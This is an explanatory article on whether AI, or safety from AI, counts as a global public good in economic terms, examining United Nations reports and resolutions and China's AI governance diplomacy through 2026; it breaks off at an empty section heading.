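# Is AI or AI Safety the Global Public Good? Claims in United Nations and Chinese Diplomacy

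## What makes something a public good, and which parts of AI qualify

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be kept from using. Street lighting is a standard example. During the 2020s, United Nations bodies, Chinese leaders, and companies that give away their AI models began calling artificial intelligence a public good, often a "global" or "international" one. Other officials and researchers applied the same phrase to safety from AI's dangers.

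People disagree about what the world ought to share. Under the access framing, it is AI itself, or access to what AI can do. Supporters of this view point to uses in public health, climate work and economic development, and worry that a few countries and companies will keep the technology for themselves. Under the safety framing, it is protection from the harm AI could do. Supporters of this view reason that a serious accident or attack would not stop at the border of the country that built the system, so people everywhere have a stake in preventing it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe both positions in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, and one person can hold both. Xi (2026), in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, named "common prosperity" and "common security" together as aims for the technology. The two views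 conflict over particular acts, such as a company publishing a powerful model for anyone to download, which spreads the benefits and any accompanying dangers at once.

Whether either claim is correct in economic terms is a narrower question, and the answer depends on definitions economists settled between the 1950s and the 1970s.

### The two tests

Textbooks call a good public if it is non-rival and non-excludable. The American economist Paul Samuelson supplied only the first test, non-rivalry, though textbooks usually credit him with both. In a 1954 paper, he described a good for which each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). Sally can enjoy a Bruckner symphony just as well if Bob also listens to it, but she cannot eat a grain of rice that he has eaten. People's shares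 of a private good add up to the total (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = X), whereas each person has the whole of a non-rival good (x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ = X).

The economist Richard Musgrave introduced the criterion of non-excludability, which the encyclopedia dates to 1959. A good is non-excludable when there is no practical way to stop people from benefiting from it. For example, if Bob pays for a streetlight, he can't practically stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting when she walks under it. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces the definition that combines both tests to a text Musgrave wrote in 1969, and the four-box table now used to teach it to a 1973 book.

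Economists care about goods that pass both tests because they are hard to pay for. Suppose Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150 to build. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Sally pays the whole bill, she loses 50, while Bob, who can tune in regardless, gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money. Sally faces the same choice, so nobody builds the station. Economists call this free riding. Musgrave had worked out the logic in a long footnote in 1939, when, as Desmarais-Tremblay recounts, the literature could still treat free riders as a "pathological group".

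Many goods pass only one test. Fish stocks are hard to fence off, but once one boat catches a fish, no other boat can. Club goods are the opposite, easy to fence off but usable by many people at once. Economists associate them with James Buchanan's 1965 paper on clubs. A cinema, for example, can turn away anyone without a ticket, but until the seats run out, one more viewer takes nothing away from the others. Buchanan doubted that many pure public goods exist. Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) opens with his remark that "few, if any, goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness".

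"Global" adds a claim about reach. A 1999 volume edited by Inge Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern for the United Nations Development Programme popularised the term "global public good". Long and Woolley (2009) quote its definition in *Global Public Goods* and then criticise it. The definition requires benefits to be "quasi universal", meaning that they reach more than one group of countries, several and preferably all population groups, and future generations as well as the present one, or at least do not come at future generations' expense. The eradication of smallpox qualifies because it protects people in countries that contributed nothing to the campaign and people who were not yet born. A 2003 sequel set a stricter standard. In *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues call for benefits that extend to all countries, people and generations,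 and concede that this is demanding.

### Six things that "AI" may mean

"AI" is too loose a term for these tests. A modern AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by processing training data on specialised chips. The developer may publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that others can download and run even if its data and code stay private. Or the developer may keep the weights on its own machines and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Research on making such systems safe is a separate item, and so is the safety it aims to achieve.

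| What "AI" may mean | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can anyone keep others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model weights | No; a copy leaves the original intact | Hardly, once copies circulate, though the law can forbid some uses | Public good |
| A model behind a paid interface | Very little, until the provider's machines are full | Yes, by price, account or country | Club good |
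| Computing power | Yes; capacity that serves one job cannot serve another at the same time | Yes | Private good |
| Training data | No | Easily for private archives, with difficulty for text on the open web | Public good if published, club good if not |
| Published safety research | No | Not from the ideas, though a journal can charge for the article | Public good |
| Absence of an AI catastrophe | No | No | Global public good |

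Blomquist and colleagues classify computing power as rival and excludable, and treat knowledge from safety research as largely a public good. The rows on weights, paid interfaces and data are based only on the definitions, and their borderline cases are debatable.

Model weights show most clearly why there is no single answer to whether AI as a whole is a public good. Weights are always non-rival, because copying the file takes nothing from the original, but whether they are excludable depends on what their owner does. While the weights sit on a company's servers, the company can decide who uses them. Once it uploads them and other people download copies, it cannot take those copies back. The same file has then moved from one box of the table to another. Kaul and colleagues call a good potentially public if it is non-rival, non-excludable or both. It is public in fact only when it is available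 for all to consume, which often depends on technology and policy. A model behind a paid interface is potentially public, but its owner has chosen not to make it available to everyone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that land is excludable because courts will enforce the owner's right to it, while a fence mostly signals the owner's wishes. A government could similarly forbid its citizens to use certain published model weights. Such a ban would constrain banks and universities, which take legal advice, much more than a private person with a copy on a hard disk. Publication is therefore close to irreversible in practice.

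Computing power stays rival whatever anyone publishes. The encyclopedia notes that the idea of a steam engine is a public good, while any particular steam engine is rival and excludable. Weights resemble the idea and chips resemble the engine, so someone who downloads a large model but has no hardware to run it has a perfect copy of a public good that they can't use. A country in that position gains less from an open release than the word "open" suggests, and may end up renting machines from the same foreign companies whose paid services it hoped to avoid.

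Access to a model through a paid interface is partly rival. The model itself is non-rival, but answering each request takes chip time, so a provider has to ration access when its machines are full. Long and Woolley's example of a club good, a swimming pool, is likewise non-rival "up to a point".

Whether training data is a public good depends on whether it is published. A public web page remains available to other developers after one has copied it. Hospital records and publishers' archives are also non-rival, but their holders can deny access to them. A developer can also gather open material, clean it at great expense and keep the resulting collection private, making it a club good with one member. The same distinction applies to safety research. Blomquist and colleagues list academic journals among their examples of club goods, but note that AI safety researchers have customarily posted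 their papers and code for free.

Of everything in the table, the last row most clearly passes both tests. One person's escape from a worldwide disaster doesn't use up anyone else's, and no country could keep the escape to itself. Long and Woolley give a reason to be wary of this result, arguing that abstract things pass the tests because they are abstract. Everyone can have health without taking it from others, but a surgeon cannot operate on two people at once, and a hospital can choose whom to admit. Peace is a global public good, but peacekeeping missions go only to some places. In AI, the absence of catastrophe is public, while the inspectors, testing laboratories and secure data centres that might bring it about are scarce and mostly belong to somebody. The access framing also benefits from abstraction, because "the benefits of AI for humanity" sounds more like a public good than a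 monthly subscription does.

Long and Woolley's other complaint is that the phrase lumps together two problems with different solutions. If people can use a good without paying, nobody wants to pay for it and too little is produced. Restricting access to those who pay may get the good made, but it shuts out people who could be served at almost no extra cost. They quote the economist Lawrence Summers, in whose view knowledge ends up either underproduced or underused. AI developers face the same dilemma, because training a model costs a great deal and copying it costs almost nothing. A company that charges for access can recover its costs but excludes users it could serve cheaply, while a company that gives the weights away reaches those users but must find its money elsewhere. Calling AI a public good leaves open which of these problems a policy should fix.

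It also leaves open who makes decisions about the good. Kaul and colleagues propose considering together how public a good is in three respects: who consumes it, who makes decisions about it, and how its net benefits are distributed. They think global public goods are typically highly public in consumption but much less so in decision-making. An open-weight release is an extreme case, since the whole world can use the model but one company chose to publish it.

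### Public bads and weakest links

A thing can pass the tests for a public good and still be harmful. *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by Buchanan on Econlib, gives the orthodox definition: once the good exists, excluding anyone from its enjoyment ("positive or negative") is inefficient. Economists call the negative kind a public bad. Examples from Kaul and colleagues include pollution, crime and computer viruses.

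A freely available thing can be a public good and also produce a public bad. Suppose a published model helps a small clinic translate its leaflets and also helps a criminal write convincing fraudulent messages in forty languages. The clinic chose to download the model, but the people who receive the messages have no way to opt out. Both effects arise because the publisher cannot exclude anyone from using the model. The two tests do not measure whether the benefit outweighs the harm, which depends on the particular model and its users.

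Prevention raises a further difficulty, which depends on how separate efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) defines a weakest-link good as one where the amount available to everybody equals the smallest amount any one contributor provides. If each landowner on a low-lying island builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast, the height of the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods.

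Safety from AI would be like the sea wall to the extent that one careless developer could endanger everyone, but some parts of it would be different. A method for making models reliable could be a best-shot good, Hirshleifer's opposite case, where only the largest contribution counts. Once one laboratory found the method and published it, the rest could copy it.

### The Chinese term and the moral sense

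Speakers in diplomatic settings often use the phrase without either test in mind. The Chinese diplomatic term is *guoji gonggong chanpin* (国际公共产品), which translators write as "international public good" in some texts and "public product" in others. *Chanpin* means "product", and "public product" conveys the Chinese usage better because a product has a maker. The term refers to something that a responsible major country supplies to others. Chinese officials have used it for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. A Chinese speech may count a port or a training course as an international public good, although neither is one in the textbook sense, because a port can turn ships away and a course has a fixed number of places.

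The English translation also has associations that the Chinese lacks. "Public good" differs only by an article from "the public good", meaning the common benefit, and Long and Woolley say that the term appeals partly because it sounds pleasant. In the Nautilus Institute's *What are global public goods?*, an international public good benefits more than one country, as NATO's collective defence does, but only a global one benefits all countries. An English reader who knows that distinction may take "international" in the translated phrase as a narrower promise than the speaker intends.

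The Chinese usage is similar to an idea in Western theory. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger held that a stable world economy is a public good, that countries left to themselves will free-ride on it, and that a leading country therefore has to take responsibility for providing it. In both cases, one country supplies the good and others receive it. But Kindleberger started from free riding, which is a problem with goods that the supplier cannot withhold. The Chinese usage starts from the supplier's standing and includes things the supplier could withhold, such as training places, equipment or access to a model. This difference matters a great deal to recipients, because a supplier that can withdraw a gift has influence over them.

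Long and Woolley object that Kindleberger's language is too easy on powerful interests. When a great power supplies stability, they want to know whose stability it is and on whose terms. Their objection applies to AI with little change, and equally to American and Chinese suppliers.

"Public good" also has a moral sense, meaning something that ought to be available to all. Speakers use this sense whenever they say that AI *should be* a public good. They mean that people ought to have AI whether or not the market would provide it, whereas the economic definition describes how a good behaves, such as a streetlight being non-rival. The moral claim does not imply that a state must provide AI. Kaul and colleagues call it a widespread misconception that public goods are state-provided, and private companies publish many of the open-weight models.

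Schooling is the closest parallel. A place in a classroom is rival and excludable, but most governments offer one to every child. Kaul and colleagues describe basic education as an essentially private good that societies make public by design. Musgrave gave needs of this sort a separate name, merit wants. These are needs so important to a community that it will not leave them to the market, even where the market could meet them. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, Musgrave's first examples were housing for the poor, school lunches and health care.

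Much of the access framing is a claim that AI is a merit good in Musgrave's sense, and it is stronger when its supporters say so. Computing power is rival, but that does not refute this claim, just as crowded classrooms do not refute the case for schools. Supporters then have to show that people need AI badly enough to justify the expense, and say who will pay for the chips and electricity, which cannot be copied as model weights can. The United Nations' category of "digital public good" draws on both the economic and the moral sense of the term, since it covers open software, data, AI models, standards and content, but only if they meet set conditions.

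## What the United Nations has called a public good

United Nations officials have connected the phrase "public good" with AI in two ways, neither of which covers AI as a whole. Since 2020 they have counted open AI models among "digital public goods". In 2024 an advisory body to the Secretary-General applied the stronger phrase "global public good" to shared scientific knowledge about AI. When governments took up the advisory body's proposals later that year, they committed to pooling knowledge but left funding for access voluntary.

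### Open models as digital public goods

The first usage is "digital public goods". In the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020), Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide effort to create them. He took the idea from a 20-member panel, led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, that had reported the year before. He wrote that the internet had begun as a publicly managed network where people habitually shared code, but that the open part had shrunk and the people who most needed useful information often could not get it.

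The UN's digital office restates the definition in *Promoting open-source solutions for a more equitable world*. The definition covers open-source software, open data, open AI models, open standards and open content. These should respect privacy and other applicable laws, follow standards and best practices, and "do no harm".

The first half of that definition is close to the economists' tests, while the second half sets moral and legal conditions. A table of rainfall records can easily meet those conditions, but it is much harder to establish that a general-purpose language model does, because its publisher does not know how people who download it will use it.

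In 2020, Guterres gave AI only a secondary role. His example was the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014 and 2015, when health workers used aggregated data that its holders had made public. He thought AI could help produce "digital public goods in the form of actionable real-time and predictive insights". On this account, the public good is the outbreak warning, and AI is a means of producing it. A published warning also meets the two economic tests more easily than most AI systems do.

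Guterres didn't think openness would be enough for everyone to use digital public goods. He wrote that most were still hard to access because their languages and content suited some users better than others and because many places lacked the necessary infrastructure. Even a good open tool needed money and support before it worked at scale. In 2019 about 19 per cent of people in the least developed countries used the internet, against nearly 87 per cent in developed countries, so most people in the poorest countries could not have downloaded an open model.

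The General Assembly has since used similar words. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *A UN resolution in favor of ICTs for Sustainable Development* quotes an Assembly resolution that encourages access to digital public goods, which "may include" open AI models. The quoted passage requires them to comply with international and domestic law, but leaves out "do no harm".

By 2026 UN officials had instead added conditions for calling an AI system a digital public good. The United Nations' *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods Report* (2026), a June announcement of research with United Nations University Macau and the Asian Development Bank, says that "openness alone is not enough". To qualify, an AI system must also show public value, accountability, safeguards and local relevance. If a company only publishes its model's weights, the model would not qualify, though it could still be a public good in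 the economists' sense. Governments and companies that cite the UN category to support open models are therefore relying on a standard that many open models may not meet.

### Knowledge about AI as a global public good

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries. They came from governments, companies and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. The body produced two reports, both called *Governing AI for Humanity*.

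The interim report came out on 21 December 2023. The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) describes the report's main proposal as a list of seven functions for international governance, such as looking for emerging risks and helping countries to collaborate on data, computing capacity and talent. The report also set out guiding principles: AI should be governed "by and for the benefit of all" and "in the public interest", and governments should promote "data commons" alongside it. In these principles, "public" describes the purpose of governing AI and "commons" describes data. Some governments later asked the advisory body how to define the public interest.

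The United Nations' final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), uses the phrase "global public good" once in the summary and once in the chapter on recommendations, both times about pooling scientific knowledge of AI. A few companies with expensive laboratories know far more about AI than most governments do, and officials elsewhere struggle to tell real progress from hype. If each country tried to close that gap alone, many would repeat one another's work. Pooling knowledge at the global level would instead allow "joint investment in a global public good". The report's other references to public goods are looser.

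| Phrase in the final report | What the advisory body applied it to |
|---|---|
| "Global public good" | Pooled scientific knowledge about AI |
| "The public good" | The general welfare, as the aim of public research and of sharing AI's benefits |
| "Digital Public Goods" | The name of an existing UN-backed standard for AI systems |
| "Data commons" | Training data that several developers can use |
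| "AI commons" | Shared models that partners train on pooled data |
| "Public interest" | The aim of governance, and uses such as forecasting floods and pandemics |

The members did not call AI, or access to it, a global public good anywhere in the body of the report. The closest term they used was "AI commons". Their example was a project in which countries pool disease records and weather data, with privacy safeguards, so that researchers can train models to predict the health effects of climate change. The members wrote that a marketplace of interoperable and trustworthy models would serve the public interest better than the existing marketplace, but they did not think the public interest required AI to be free of charge.

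Knowledge fits the term "public good" well, and joint funding is the usual answer to free riding. The advisory body's proposal was also inexpensive, because its panel of 30 to 50 experts would work as volunteers and mainly collect and interpret existing research. The panel would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. It would also publish quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and special reports when new risks emerged.

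But companies hold part of the relevant knowledge and can keep it private. The United Nations' final report urged them to share information but gave the proposed panel no power to require it. A panel that works from published papers could produce a reliable summary and still miss the most important facts about the newest systems.

The knowledge would also be useful under either framing. A health ministry needs to know whether a diagnostic tool works before spending money on it, and a regulator needs to know whether a new model can help someone attack a power grid. The advisory body gave the panel both jobs, and so did not have to choose between the framings.

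### A floor under the AI divide

The advisory body dealt with access under other headings, and in more detail. It found that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country. Its members admitted that this figure is a rough guide, because most of those clusters lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs. Two countries held half of the data centres in the largest class. About half of the leading health care data sets came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America.

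Three of the seven recommendations in the United Nations' final report respond to these gaps. The first is a network of UN-affiliated training centres, with one or two in each region. The centres would train officials and researchers, lend out computing time and provide data for local projects. Members compared the network to a distributed version of CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states share equipment that none would build alone. They noted that much computing capacity lies idle between peaks of demand, so partners could take turns using it.

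A global fund would pay for part of this. The advisory body listed shared computers for training small and medium-sized models, a place for developers to adapt open-source models with local data, and carefully checked data sets in fields where companies see no profit. One suggested use was a model that trains farmers in their own language. Users would pay reasonable fees towards running costs.

The third measure, a global framework for training data, would consist of definitions, standards and model contracts. It would also encourage data trusts, in which patients, farmers or organisations let trustees decide who may use their data and for what. The framework would not create new rights over data.

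Most of what these measures would provide is not a public good by the tests of the last section. A trainer's time is as rival as computing power, and a data trust exists to exclude people, since its members would not contribute to it otherwise. The advisory body seems to have known this, since it asked for "a floor under the AI divide" and called it unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to obtain. It proposed a minimum ration of scarce things, which fits Musgrave's concept of merit wants.

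Its survey of about 70 experts supports the emphasis on scarce inputs. The experts rated the obstacles that poorer countries face in using AI. Weak communications infrastructure scored highest, at 4.46 out of 5, followed by lack of computing power at 4.44. Lack of access to existing models scored 3.93, below shortages of skilled people and data. Publishing model weights removes the access obstacle but does little about electricity, chips or training, which an adviser to a finance ministry in a poor country might reasonably ask for first.

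The advisory body put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including gifts in kind, and noted that this was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. It also mentioned a company in the global South that had spent $70 million renting processors to train one language model over three months. The lower estimate, $350 million, would have paid for five such runs, but it was about six times what the UN's Joint SDG Fund, a general fund for development projects, received in 2023. Private donors had given that fund a total of $83,155 since 2017.

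### The 118 countries

The report's best-known finding is that 118 countries had endorsed none of seven international initiatives on AI rules from outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had endorsed all seven. The initiatives ranged from the 2019 principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, to the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

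Of the 54 African states, 48 had joined none. The same was true of 25 of the 33 states in Latin America and the Caribbean and 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific. Every country in the UN's Western European and Others group had joined at least one. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* briefing slides put nine of the excluded countries among the top 60 AI nations.

The choice of sample accounts for some of this. Five of the initiatives came from bodies with limited membership, including the G7, which has only seven member countries. The other two came from summits where the host invited the participants. The advisory body left out the UN's own General Assembly resolutions and the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, because they were open to everyone. It did not count a country as a participant merely because the European Union or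 the African Union took part. It conceded that the seven initiatives were not always comparable. The number therefore measures absence from the forums where richer states had held most of their discussions about AI, and is little evidence of whether those forums achieved anything.

The absence of some governments still affected the agenda. Members of the advisory body observed that the main initiatives had paid little attention to access to computing power, training data, help with building capacity, or discrimination against marginalised groups. Excluded governments might have raised these concerns had they taken part. The summits had helped 20 to 30 countries agree on questions of AI safety, but even there attendance changed. China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed the declaration at Bletchley Park but not the ministerial statement at Seoul six months later.

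### What the final report makes of risk

The advisory body surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries in May 2024. Seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially worse or more widespread within 18 months. Damage to the reliability of information worried the most people (78 per cent), followed by military use by states (75 per cent) and inequality from concentrated control of the technology (74 per cent). Fewer than half were as concerned about AI systems acting in ways nobody intended, which includes the loss of human control, the main subject of much of the AI safety literature. The UN recruited respondents through its own networks and their referrals, and half came from the Western group, so the percentages can't be generalized to the whole profession.

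In the United Nations' final report, the members called a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand". They instead sorted risks by whether they would harm individuals, politics and society, the economy or the environment. The economic risks include dependence on foreign technology, overuse of AI and "underuse of AI". The last item makes lack of access to AI a risk, so the scheme covers both a hospital that misdiagnoses patients with a faulty AI tool and a hospital that has no tool. Both failures can kill patients, but they call for opposite responses, and a government that wants to spread AI quickly could cite the list as readily as one that wants to slow it down.

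The members were firmer on military use, writing that machines should not make decisions to kill and backing the call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They discussed an international agency with powers to inspect and enforce as a possibility for later, but did not recommend one.

They also left open whether developers should publish the weights of very powerful models, the question on which access and safety conflict most directly. They listed open models among the shared resources that countries need, but suggested workshops on the limits, "if any", of open-source approaches to the most advanced AI, and wanted the scientific panel to work out degrees of openness. In their view, publishing only the weights is not enough, because outsiders also need some account of the training data to judge how a model behaves.

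The discussion is plainly confused about open-source models. The members wrote that most are available as programming interfaces, with the original code withheld. A reader who took this for openness would mistake a club good for a public good.

### Two resolutions and a compact

While the advisory body was at work, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, both without a vote. The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, adopted in March 2024, and China led on resolution 78/311, adopted that July. Neither is binding, and both leave out military uses.

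The American text is about AI systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy". It calls on governments and developers to identify and test for risks before they deploy a system, and on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. It also calls for help for developing countries and presents this as part of the same programme. China's text is narrower and concentrates on capacity-building: training, infrastructure, exchanges of knowledge and cooperation between developing countries. It mentions safety, but not as its main subject. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which clearly bears on American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China.

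Either government could accept the other's text without giving up much, because the American resolution did not require anyone to submit a model for inspection and the Chinese one did not require anyone to share models or chips. The advisory body interpreted the two resolutions generously, as a sign that the leading AI nations recognised the need to include the rest of the world. The resolutions show that UN texts can endorse both safety and access as long as no one has to make sacrifices for either. China also pursued its own version of the access agenda outside these texts, in the initiatives described in the next section.

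Heads of government adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, three days after the advisory body published its final report. The Compact keeps open AI models on the list of digital public goods and takes up several of the advisory body's recommendations. Governments committed to establishing an independent scientific panel on AI, with members from all regions, and to starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance among states and other interested parties. They asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took account of the advisory body's idea for a fund. They also asked him to propose a UN office that would build on the existing office of his technology envoy.

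So governments promised the inexpensive item that the advisory body had called a global public good, but asked for further study of the UN fund, which would have bought computing time. During the same summit, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a $120 million fund for AI education and training around the world. That is about a third of the lower estimate for one year of the UN fund. Kaul and colleagues' distinction between who consumes a good and who makes decisions about it applies here, because a single company had set the amount and would choose the purpose.

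### The scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and the American objection

The Assembly settled the details in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they are to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it may not tell governments what to do. The panel's remit excludes military AI. The resolution scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, and the panel is to present its findings at these meetings.

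Consensus ended when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 people Guterres had recommended, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had taken the same position in the Security Council in September 2025, when he rejected attempts by international bodies to bring AI under centralised control.

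The panel can neither make rules nor inspect laboratories, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel may lead to than as a complaint about its current powers. Supporters compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports gave governments a shared body of evidence and became the starting point for treaty negotiations. The advisory body made the same comparison and hoped that the AI panel would inform the Dialogue in a similar way. A government that opposes binding global rules on AI has reason to resist an institution that could make such rules easier to write.

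American opposition can affect what the panel's reports contain, even though American officials can still read them. Several of the companies that know most about frontier models are American, and they may hesitate to share unpublished results with a body their government considers illegitimate. Even if the UN appoints experts from every region, the panel may still depend on a few companies to disclose what they know.

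### Whether access crowds out safety

Three of the advisory body's seven recommendations would spread the means of building and using AI, but none would let anyone inspect a dangerous system or stop its release, which people who put safety first will object to. The members reported that the case for an agency with enforcement powers "has not been made thus far" and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. A large assembly can also agree on access more easily than on restraint, because recipients gain from access, donors can decide later how much to give, and nobody has to stop doing anything. Restraint would fall mainly on a few powerful states and their companies, which can refuse it. A forum that works by consensus will therefore tend to produce many statements about access and very few about restraint, whatever its members privately fear.

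Parts of the United Nations' final report count against this objection. The proposed fund would pay for safety testing tools as well as computing time, and training centres would teach risk assessment. The members also wanted the new UN office to begin its work on the policy dialogue by addressing risk thresholds and safety frameworks. A country that learns to run and test AI systems gains some ability to notice for itself when one is dangerous, rather than relying on others' assurances.

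The advisory body's main answer was that rules on AI need broad consent. It argued that they must reach the whole world to prevent a race to the bottom, in which companies or governments cut safety to attract business, and that a prohibition would be enforceable only with worldwide support. States that had no part in writing a rule have less reason to adopt it, and less ability to do so if they lack trained officials. The members pointed to climate policy, where poorer countries receive help with the costs so that they can join the common effort. On this view, providing access to AI is partly a way to secure cooperation on safety. However, the advisory body did not make its help conditional on following any rule, so a government could accept the training and the computing time and still decline to cooperate. Proposals that tie access to cooperation on safety come later.

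If only a few companies in two or three countries can build the most dangerous systems, an agreement among those countries would cover most of the danger, and the consent of the other 190 would add legitimacy but little protection. The advisory body partly answered this objection in a footnote, which observed that the cost of building a system of any given ability keeps falling, even while the cost of the most advanced systems rises. A small group of states could therefore hold back the newest capabilities only for a time. As each capability becomes cheaper, more governments and companies can build it, and safety begins to depend on the weakest participant, as with Hirshleifer's sea wall. The rules would then need the cooperation of countries that, in 2024, belonged to none of the seven initiatives.

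## China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In October 2023, the same month Guterres convened his advisory body, China published a Global AI Governance Initiative, promising every country an equal right to develop AI. In July 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and by November 38 governments had signed the founding agreement. In between, Chinese leaders began using the phrase "international public good". They apply it both to what AI should become and to things China gives other countries, which are very different claims.

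### The 2023 initiative

Xi announced the initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. The English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), is about two pages long, and China also circulated the text at the United Nations as document A/78/565. China does not use the phrase "public good" in it, but comes closest when it asks countries to share what they know about AI and "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". A model that anyone may download would pass both of the economists' tests for a public good, so China was in effect asking for one in 2023.

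The initiative's central claim is that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". Under this right, others may not interfere, but nobody has to supply anything. Laos would have the same right as the United States but could do much less with it. In a separate paragraph, China called for assistance to developing countries, but it did not specify who would provide the money or how much.

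The rights also belong to countries rather than to people. China wanted AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in another state's affairs. This would reassure a government that censors its press, but its citizens might end up with a less useful product.

China also objected to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries, and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. This was clearly aimed at the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules the day before Xi spoke. China had the most to gain from these objections, since few other governments were trying to buy chips that the United States would refuse to sell. But other countries had some reason to share the complaint. In January 2025 the outgoing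 Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. Officials in countries such as Indonesia or Brazil could reasonably conclude that their access to chips depended on which US administration was in office.

China proposed safety tests based on levels of risk, with stricter management for riskier systems. It asked developers to make their models more explainable and predictable and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It did not define the levels, say who would run the tests, or specify the level of risk at which a developer would have to stop.

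These safety requests are hard to reconcile with the request for open-source release. China wanted AI systems that people can review, monitor and trace. Outsiders can review an open-weight model more easily than a closed one because they have its weights. But once people have copied the model onto their own machines, the developer can't monitor how they use it. A government that takes both requests seriously has to decide how dangerous a model must be before monitoring matters more than openness, and the initiative contains no guidance on that decision.

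At the end of its Global AI Governance Initiative, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI. It later founded the World AI Cooperation Organization outside that framework.

### What AI should become, and what China provides

The phrase "international public good" entered China's AI diplomacy in July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese government issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan there, in which it said AI could be an international public good that benefits humanity. On 26 July, according to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, the government also proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. Premier Li Qiang presented the proposal.

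On 1 November 2025, at a meeting of leaders from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, in Gyeongju, South Korea, Xi presented the proposed organization as a way to make AI a public good for the international community. In June 2026 the State Council Information Office, the government's press arm, released a white paper on China's proposals for global governance. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that officials used the white paper's launch to announce that China was speeding up preparations for the new body and to invite other countries to join.

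Xi used different wording at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. In *Full text* (2026), the official English version of his speech, he said that China, "as a responsible major country", is always committed to "providing international public goods relating to AI". Xinhua's account of the same day, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), kept the older wording and described the organization as a step to "make AI an international public good that benefits all".

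The older formula is a claim about the whole technology. For AI to become a public good, people everywhere must be able to use it, including people whose governments are on bad terms with Beijing. Chinese companies would have to publish their best models, or somebody would have to pay them for access. The claim would turn out to be false if the strongest models stayed behind paid interfaces in two countries.

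Xi's formula is much easier to satisfy. China can provide goods "relating to AI" by running a single training course, without any change in who owns the models. His own examples were a UN resolution, an action plan on capacity-building, an initiative on using AI across the economy, and the proposal for the organization. All but the last are documents, which any number of people can read but which don't provide anyone with computers.

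A plan by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, uses a third wording, "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South". Johanna Costigan quotes it in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University project's collection of comments on the speech. Of the things named in these texts, scientific knowledge best fits the economists' definition of a public good, as it did in the UN advisory body's report. But the commission names the Global South as the recipient, and published science cannot be kept for one group of countries.

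Elsewhere in his speech, Xi came closer to the larger claim when he called AI an asset that "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". Developers train models on text by people all over the world, so this could be the start of an argument that everyone has a stake in the result. Xi didn't draw that conclusion, which would apply to Chinese companies as much as to American ones.

### The pledges of July 2026

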